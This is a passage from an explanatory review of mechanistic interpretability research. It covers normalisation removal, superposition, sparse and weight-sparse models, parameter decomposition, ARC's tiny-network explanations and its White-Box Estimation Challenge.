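The learned number α controls how strongly the function squashes large values towards 1 or −1. The function acts on each entry separately and never computes σ. In the earlier example, with α equal to 1, A would contribute tanh(1) = 0.76 to "Mary" however long B's vector was.

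With Dynamic Tanh, the effects of contributions to the same entry still don't add linearly. If two components each write 1 to an entry, the result is tanh(2) = 0.96, not 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. This matters because components in a real network write to many of the same entries. Dynamic Tanh removes the shared scale but adds a nonlinearity to every entry. Baroni and colleagues object to it for this reason and prefer a purely linear replacement.

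Models with Dynamic Tanh can match or beat normalised ones. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study of toy language models, takes this as a hint that normalisation helps mainly by squashing extreme values. The GPT-2 results suggest that any such benefit matters mostly during training, since a linear replacement works nearly as well afterwards. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduced a newer function, similar to Dynamic Tanh, that outperformed both Dynamic Tanh and normalisation on images, speech and DNA. No study appears to have tested whether networks trained with either function are easier to reverse-engineer.

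### What is still difficult without it

Normalisation accounts for all the error in direct logit attribution, some self-repair, and little or none of the error in attribution patching. It seems to add even less to the work of finding and explaining a circuit. The best evidence comes from *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), in which Somani tried to prove what circuits do in models with and without normalisation.

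Removing normalisation clearly made a model with about 8,000 parameters easier to analyse. The circuit being studied chose the closing quotation mark that matched the opening one. Somani first replaced layer normalisation with a substitute made of straight-line pieces, which is easier to reason about than a division. With this substitute, the proof needed about 113,000 logical statements per connection, compared with 66,000 without normalisation. In one training run with the substitute, an attempt to prove that small disturbances couldn't change the answer was inconclusive for half of the inputs, but it succeeded for every input in a model without normalisation.

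Somani then removed all 25 normalisations from a model the size of GPT-2 Small, which raised its loss by only 0.009. Its circuits were still hard to isolate. For matching brackets, the only circuit that got all 512 new test prompts right included all 144 attention heads. For quotation marks, the model still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly after Somani ablated the two heads in the selected circuit, because other components could perform the same function. The products of queries and keys also made proofs about the original heads impractical. Somani completed a proof for quotation marks only after replacing a head's attention pattern with a short program, so the proof applies to the modified model.

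## Can training make a network easier to reverse-engineer?

Besides normalisation, researchers have tried to remove superposition by changing how they train a network. Superposition is the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a name". Some changes to training make circuits much smaller, but they can take a lot of computing power or alter what the network learns.

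### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in a very small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero at any one time. The network compresses this list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to reconstruct x:

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction in which the narrow layer stores one feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a learned list of constants.

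In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to store five features, some more important than others. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

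Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so they overlap. If each direction has length 1 and every entry of b is −0.31, the network reconstructs the features as follows:

| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before b and ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Before b and ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
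| 1 and 3 | Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 also produces a weak signal, called interference, for features 2 and 5. The constants and the ReLU remove it, and slightly longer directions would bring the 0.69 back up to 1. When features 1 and 3 are active together, their interference adds up, and the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, instead of either active feature.

Such errors are rare if the features are sparse. If each of the five is active on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on 8 per cent of inputs. If each is active on half of inputs, that rises to 81 per cent, and storing all five is no longer worthwhile.

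### Why features come before circuits

The first of the two dimensions responds to all five features, with strengths of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Ablating it would disturb all five. Any weight leading out of it carries a mixture of the five features, so a circuit drawn between dimensions would connect almost everything to everything. An analyst has to find the five feature directions before studying how the network uses them.

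Language models mix far more features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with very wide MLP layers on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each of these layers to be active at a time. When they compressed one of these layers into an ordinary dense one, each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

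A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing without changing the network, by rebuilding its internal activity h from a few entries in a long list of directions:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder scores every entry, TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the kept entries. With five entries and K = 1, the autoencoder could recover the corners of the pentagon from inputs with one active feature.

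In most networks nobody knows the true directions, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. Korznikov and colleagues could check because they knew the true directions from the neurons in their wide layers. They gave an autoencoder as many entries as there were neurons and let the same number be active. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the closest entry to each true direction scored 0.47 on average. A transcoder, which learns from the layer's input as well as its output, scored 0.71. Elimadi cites work showing that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can learn substantially different features.

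Korznikov and colleagues' model was easier to interpret than an ordinary dense one. They asked a language model to describe what activates a neuron, then use that description to pick out new passages that would activate it. The language model was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would score 50 per cent. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 66.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from limiting how many neurons could be active.

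### Setting most weights to zero

A stricter approach limits the connections themselves. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places, which made the model less likely to spread a feature across many of them.

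For each of 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, a pruning program searched the models for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a target. It replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average. The circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

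The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections:

1. In an early MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should become too weak in a very long list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would then close a nested list incorrectly, and it did.

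The researchers spent roughly one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand, one of the few published figures for this kind of work. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, and they didn't time the same work on a dense model, so the time saved is unknown.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but made it less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described scaling past this point as a challenge, and nobody appears to have published a larger training run. In *The difference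 between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside that the team accepted in return for clean circuits.

Most of the remaining weights are still hard to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight at a time to zero and asked a language model to write a rule for where the predictions changed. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. On new text, 15.0 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense ones. A passing rule describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it contributes.

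### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit may also misrepresent the model it comes from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work of Gao and colleagues using models trained on stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a man's name and "when" a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similar small units) that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten.

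A second test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him", matching the gender of the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one man's name and one woman's, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs met the error target. Many of those 77 circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81 per cent in those cases.

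One cause was layer normalisation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies the remaining nodes' outputs. When Drori froze the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error. Another possible cause, suggested by a researcher who commented on the post, is that a pruning program with many nodes to choose from can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel.

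Drori replaced removed activity with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced it with averages. Drori accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results also concern the pruning program more than the sparse training. But circuit size was the main evidence that the sparse models were easier to understand, and nobody has yet shown that these models have as large an advantage under a stricter test.

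### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Elimadi used it to test whether simpler internal features lead to smaller circuits, although the method isn't designed to make models easier to interpret.

Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same billion tokens in the same order. The standard version trained normally. For the robust version, half of the training loss came from text in which an attack had slightly shifted each token's vector to raise the loss. The attack searched for these shifts in ten steps and limited them to a tenth of the average vector's length. After training, both versions chose the right name more than 99 per cent of the time in indirect object identification.

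The robust model's features looked simpler. Sparse autoencoders reproduced its activity at one layer with 2.65 per cent less error, and 1,196 of their features were active at the important positions in the task, compared with 1,612 for the standard model. Elimadi then counted the connections between heads and MLP layers that each circuit needed to reach several levels of faithfulness:

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
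|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model would leave an analyst far fewer connections to examine for a nearly complete account of the behaviour, but it would not help with a rough account. The counts are coarse because Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, each about twice the one before. A tie at 1,000 means that both models reached the target between 513 and 1,000 connections.

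Simpler features didn't always mean smaller circuits, partly because the autoencoders described what the model stored at one layer, while the circuit included connections throughout the network. A model can store fewer features and still pass them through many connections.

In the standard model, the first 1,000 connections brought faithfulness to 87 per cent, but the next 7,000 added only four percentage points. This suggests a core of strong connections and a long tail of weak ones, which matter only when the faithfulness target is high. In the robust model, faithfulness rose more slowly at first as connections were added, and the tail was shorter. Elimadi didn't test what caused the difference.

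The eightfold gap at 95 per cent is probably overstated. The robust circuit reached 97 per cent with 2,000 connections but fell to 92 per cent with 4,000, before rising to 98 per cent with 8,000. If a circuit has to stay above the target as it grows, the robust model needs 8,000 connections and the gap is only twofold. The dip doesn't affect the fourfold gap at 90 per cent.

The robust models' advantage at high faithfulness appeared in all four that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text. In that pair, the robust model also needed fewer connections at 70 per cent faithfulness, so the earlier finding that the standard model needed fewer at that level may not be reliable. All the models came from GPT-2 Small, and their performance matched only on indirect object identification. On a second task, completing a range of years, the robust model scored 0.44 and the standard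 one 0.67, so a smaller circuit for that task might only reflect weaker ability.

### Building concepts into the model

Instead of hoping that training will produce readable features, developers can specify some in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. Before their model scores the possible next tokens, it splits its final internal state into three parts:

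- known concepts, which match the labels;
- unknown concepts, which the model learns for itself to capture what the labels miss;
- a residual, which contains whatever is left.

Each token's score is the sum of the contributions from these parts, so a user can see exactly how much each known concept added. Madsen and colleagues measured how well the model detected the labelled concepts in new text, how little the known and unknown parts overlapped, how much of a prediction came from concepts rather than the residual, and how well the tokens each concept promoted matched its label. A language model rated this last match from 1 to 5.

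All four measures improved as training computation increased about a thousandfold. The drop in performance stayed small and didn't grow with scale. The largest model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

These results don't show that larger models become easier to reverse-engineer. The measures cover only the module at the end of the network, where a user can see that a concept such as "publishing" raised the score for "editor", but not how the layers below identified the text as being about publishing. The third measure also counts known and unknown concepts together. If known concepts contribute 1 to a score, unknown concepts 8 and the residual 1, the measure is 90 per cent, even though known concepts account for only a tenth of the total.

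### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition leaves the original model as it is and trains a new description of its weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each input. Training checks that the output barely changes when the other pieces are partly or completely removed, in many combinations. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because two important pieces that cancel each other out could be removed without changing the output.

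*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied this method to a two-layer transformer that learned an induction task. The method recovered the two expected steps. The query and key matrices in both layers and the value matrix in the first layer each needed one piece. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The pieces reproduced the model's output almost perfectly but matched the first layer's attention less well, so the description was incomplete even for this small model.

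Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. The model needed 96 pieces for them. Removing the pieces specific to Bryant's first and last names made "basketball" much less likely and barely affected "golf". With so little text, most pieces are unused, and training can create a new mechanism in them instead of finding the existing one. To discourage this, they often replaced only some of the layers, so that the new pieces had to work with the original weights.

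*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the method to a whole language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position. Removing random amounts of the others raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, equivalent to stopping the model's training after 27 per cent. Removing them completely was equivalent to stopping after about 8 to 12 per cent.

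A search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces could make the output completely wrong. The pieces show which parts of the weights influence one another, but the study doesn't yet give the full computation from input to output.

A method that needs fewer resources also uses sparse connections. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each weight matrix as the product of two matrices made mostly of zeros. Their method matched the accuracy of transcoders and similar methods with less than 1 per cent of the data, and its circuits needed fewer connections to reproduce the same behaviour. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, although they had to retrain the nonzero values to stop errors from building up. In the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one matrix.

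### Does the easier model explain the ordinary one?

A model trained for study can be easy to understand but solve the task differently from the model people use. Zhong and colleagues found that changing how much of its attention a network could learn was enough to switch it from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm. Removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium stopped certain neurons from regulating its confidence. Adversarial training also changed what GPT-2 Small could do, as the results on year ranges show.

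The best evidence that sparse and dense models share mechanisms comes from the bracket circuit. Gao and colleagues used it to predict that long lists would cause errors in the sparse model, and the same lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The same tokens also tended to be easy or hard for both kinds of model to predict. Both results suggest that the models work in similar ways, but different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

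A more direct method links the two models during training. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translated between their internal activity before every attention and MLP layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark, as expected if both models use the same information.

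A second edit had a weaker effect. In Python, a line reading "while True" ends with a colon, but "return True" doesn't. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of line made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True". Both tests used four-layer models and a single hand-picked feature. They show that the dense model uses information corresponding to that feature, but not that it computes the feature through the same connections as the sparse model.

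Sparse training still takes a lot of compute when bridges are used, so Gao and colleagues suggest applying the method to narrow sets of tasks, such as those in which a model might deceive its users. An analyst would then have a readable model of one important behaviour and could test each part of the explanation by making the corresponding edit in the dense model.

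## How large a network has been fully understood?

The answer depends on what counts as full understanding. Nanda and colleagues described their modular addition network, which has 512 MLP neurons, as fully reverse-engineered. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, uses a stricter standard. The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, or individual weights. ARC has so far been unable to fully understand a network with 432 parameters.

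Both networks come from *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. Its networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and each is trained on a simple task. ARC thinks researchers aiming for complete explanations have spent too little time on slightly complex networks, compared with the time they have spent partly explaining enormous ones.

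### What ARC counts as an explanation

To explain why a network performs well, ARC tries to produce a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's average behaviour deduced from its weights rather than from running it on samples. If a network has to choose between ten positions, 10 per cent is a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. Unlike the compact proofs described earlier, a mechanistic estimate doesn't have to guarantee anything about the worst case.

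ARC grades these estimates in two ways. One is to compare their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, running it on N random inputs and counting the right answers gives a mean squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 1,000 samples typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to do at least as well with the same compute. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the network, made for example by adding noise to the weights. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) use the term "matching sampling principle" for the belief that some mechanistic method can always match sampling.

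The other test, surprise accounting, measures coincidences in bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row carry ten bits. High accuracy is surprising to someone who knows nothing about the network. A good explanation makes it less surprising, but the explanation may rely on coincidences too, such as two weights being almost equal. ARC adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is given. It considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. That number can't exceed the bits needed to store the weights.

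### Ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network reads one number $x_t$ at a time and updates a list of hidden neurons, h:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t)$$

After the last number, a third matrix converts h into a score for each position.

The smallest network ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with every weight set to 1 or −1. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step, then 2 and 0 after the second. The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly chooses the 3.

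The trained network does something similar with less tidy weights. It is linear in any region of inputs where the same ReLUs are active. If we plot the first input against the second, these regions are wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. The network is right whenever Δ has the same sign as $x_0 - x_1$.

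In four of the six wedges, the relative sizes of the two coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so the network changes its answer along a line tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian away from $x_0 = x_1$. It is wrong over that angle on each side of the origin, a total of about 1/2,048 of a radian. Because the inputs are Gaussian, every direction is equally likely, and the predicted error rate is this total divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

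The surprise in this explanation comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients are nearly equal in the other two wedges | 22 |

Training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate, so 40 bits plausibly matches how much optimisation it did. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

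The method checks the wedges one by one, which is close to brute force. This works because the network applies a ReLU only four times to each input. The 432-parameter network does so 160 times, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. A region-by-region explanation of that network would contain far more bits than its weights and take much longer than sampling.

### Thirty-two parameters

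The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC again divided the inputs into regions, but used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. The hand-built network for two numbers has a simple symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps its two neurons and reverses its scores, so an analyst who has checked half of the inputs knows the result for the rest. Symmetries in a trained network are usually inexact, so relying on them saves computation but introduces some error.

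ARC produced two estimates for this network, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks they more or less amount to a full understanding, though this is less clear than for the smaller network. ARC also used what it had learned to build an improved version of the network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

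### 432 parameters

The network that ARC couldn't fully explain has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC started by looking for groups of neurons that take little input from the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form one such group, and together they keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the previous sum of the two neurons, and neuron 4 records how far the new number exceeds that sum:

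| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neurons 6 and 7 build on this. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest input, which is 5 − 4 = 1 at the end of the table. Neuron 6 does the same without the previous input, the 5, so it holds 4 − 4 = 0. The difference between the two values shows that the previous input was the largest. Neuron 1 leaves out the input before that one.

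ARC extended this idea to build a network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time. It needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has only 16. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC hadn't explained have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to its own design. The hand-built network therefore shows one way to solve the task, but not how the trained network solves it or why the trained network makes nearly five times as many mistakes.

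The descriptions of the five understood neurons are also approximate, and ARC had no way to work out how their errors combine. ARC would consider even matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

People outside ARC have made some progress since. One found that the activity of four neurons closely fits a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Later work found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, with its angle indicating a position in the list, plus a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Ablating almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, so the network doesn't seem to have many neurons that an analyst could ignore.

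These findings came largely from watching the network run. A mechanistic estimate would require deriving the same patterns from the weights and then calculating how often they lead to the right answer. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate. In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described the problem for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models".

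Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The modular addition network has more MLP neurons than this network has weights, but a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what it does. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Nanda and colleagues weren't trying to calculate their network's accuracy using less compute than running it would take.

### Starting again from random networks

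ARC wants an algorithm that can produce mechanistic estimates for any network, rather than working its way up to language models by hand. Every network starts with random weights, so ARC decided to handle random networks first and then adapt the estimate after each training step. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and he expects the inductive step to be much harder.

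Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of random MLPs on Gaussian inputs without running the networks. Their algorithm follows the statistics of the neurons through the network:

1. Start with the averages and covariances of the inputs. A covariance measures how much two numbers vary together.
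2. At each weight matrix, calculate how the matrix changes these statistics.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the new statistics with the first few terms of a series.
4. At the end, read off the average of each output.

In the first layer, the total input to each neuron has a Gaussian distribution. If its standard deviation is σ, its average after the ReLU is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. In later layers the distributions are no longer Gaussian, so the algorithm also tracks higher-order statistics that measure how far they are from Gaussian. All these statistics are called cumulants. Averages are first-order, covariances are second-order, and the algorithm tracks every order up to a chosen limit, K.

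Width helps because each neuron in a wide network adds many weakly related numbers, and such sums are close to Gaussian. For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the best version of the algorithm was faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

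Depth hurts because each layer inherits the approximation errors of the one before and adds its own. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and $c_K$ depends only on K. With 256 neurons per layer and K = 3, going from four layers to 32 raises this limit 512-fold. Tracking higher orders is less help in a deep network too. Raising K by one divides the fraction by 64 with four layers but only by 8 with 32, and it multiplies the cost by roughly the width. Sampling doesn't have this problem, since extra layers mainly make each run slower.

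### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC turned this problem into a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Entrants wrote programs that received a random network's weights and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget the program used, with a minimum value set for that share. Lower scores were better. The organisers allowed any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

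The two main phases used networks of different shapes:

| | Width | Layers | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

In Phase 1, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One such method is the entry that skye_nygaard (2026) describes in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. It runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs, regardless of the network's weights. The inputs are arranged so evenly around a sphere that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to the fifth degree. On the public test networks, the entry scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

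Team Puffi entered both kinds of method in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Their entry combining evenly arranged inputs with a mathematical model of the early layers scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Their mechanistic entry, which *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes as based on ARC's algorithm, scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶. This was 18 times worse than their other entry, and also worse than ordinary sampling.

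*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the Phase 1 entries, describes many that used the weights in a supporting role, for example to skip neurons that were almost never active. It does not explain the entries at the top of the public ranking. The organisers removed two entries with implausibly low errors, and the entry that then came first, with a score of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, had no published method.

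The survey also includes the most direct evidence about depth. Its author compared a simple mechanistic method with ordinary sampling, at equal cost, on networks of five widths and seven depths:

| Width | Layers at which sampling caught up |
|---|---|
| 64 | Fewer than 24 |
| 128 | 24 |
| 256 | 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more |

The two methods nearly tied on the Phase 1 networks, so any improvement on ordinary sampling was enough to win. The survey also cites Team Puffi's measurements, in which the error of ARC's algorithm grew roughly as depth to the power 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4. The conjectured formula gives powers of 3 and 4.

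For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give mechanistic methods a better chance. The ratio of depth to width fell to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. This time at least one high-ranking entry relied on the network's structure. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a mechanistic method then in about tenth place, with a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, and reported that it beat sampling about 200-fold. Most of the accuracy came from higher-order statistics. ARC's example program, which tracked only averages and covariances, had a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third-order cumulants cut this to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and an approximation of the fourth-order cumulants that took little compute roughly halved the remaining error.

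The leaders at that time had slightly lower errors and used about 40 per cent less computation. Their methods were not public, and 504aldo could only guess at them, so it is not known whether the leading entries in Phase 2 used the network's structure or a better form of sampling.

All these scores are provisional because the organisers planned to decide the prizes by running the entries on new networks. They were due to announce the winners on 15 November 2026, but no final results for either phase appear to be public.

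### Beating sampling without understanding

The Phase 1 entries show a weakness in judging explanations only by error and computation. A fixed set of well-chosen inputs can beat random sampling without explaining anything about the network. ARC avoids this by requiring estimates to be mechanistic, but it defines that word only informally.

ARC spent about a person-year on an idea that might have led to a formal criterion for full understanding. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so its sum over all N grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always has a finite sum, which would make it slightly better than sampling. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for methods with this property without deciding what "mechanistic" means.

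Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found methods with a finite total squared error for several mathematical problems. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to one version of the conjecture, and a check in the proof language Lean confirmed it. The main conjecture is very likely false. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires a mechanistic method only to equal sampling, not to beat it. Even if the conjecture were true, a finite total wouldn't prove that a method is mechanistic, because methods that use evenly spread inputs often have one too.

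### Is the standard too strict?

Most uses of interpretability don't require anything like a full understanding in ARC's sense. An analyst can find the heads that copy a name, or predict that a model will close a long list incorrectly, without estimating the model's overall accuracy. Anyone who wants to know the accuracy of a 432-parameter network can run it on many inputs. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as a goal shortly before ARC released its networks.

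ARC replies that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so understanding these tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is a good argument against expecting complete explanations of large models soon. It is weaker for researchers who want to explain only one behaviour.

ARC's stronger argument is that a method that works from the weights might detect rare behaviour that sampling misses. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, testing it on 10,000 random inputs has a 99 per cent chance of missing the behaviour. Hilton reports that, on random networks, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent, using about as much computation as N samples. ARC expects even partial success on such problems to be useful. It now concentrates on matching the performance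 of sampling, which it generally considers easier than passing the surprise accounting test.

This argument supports predicting what a network will do, whether or not a person can follow the calculation. An algorithm could pass ARC's sampling test by tracking millions of statistics that nobody could read. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

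## Are larger language models harder to analyse?

Parameter count poorly predicts how hard a tiny network is to analyse, but many researchers expect it to matter for language models. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. A larger model has more to explain in total, because it has more components and abilities, but any one behaviour isn't necessarily harder to explain.

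### A 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the usual circuit methods on the 70-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 Small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, a task that requires a model to identify the right answer and output the letter in front of it. It chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the researchers could not have studied this ability in the smaller model.

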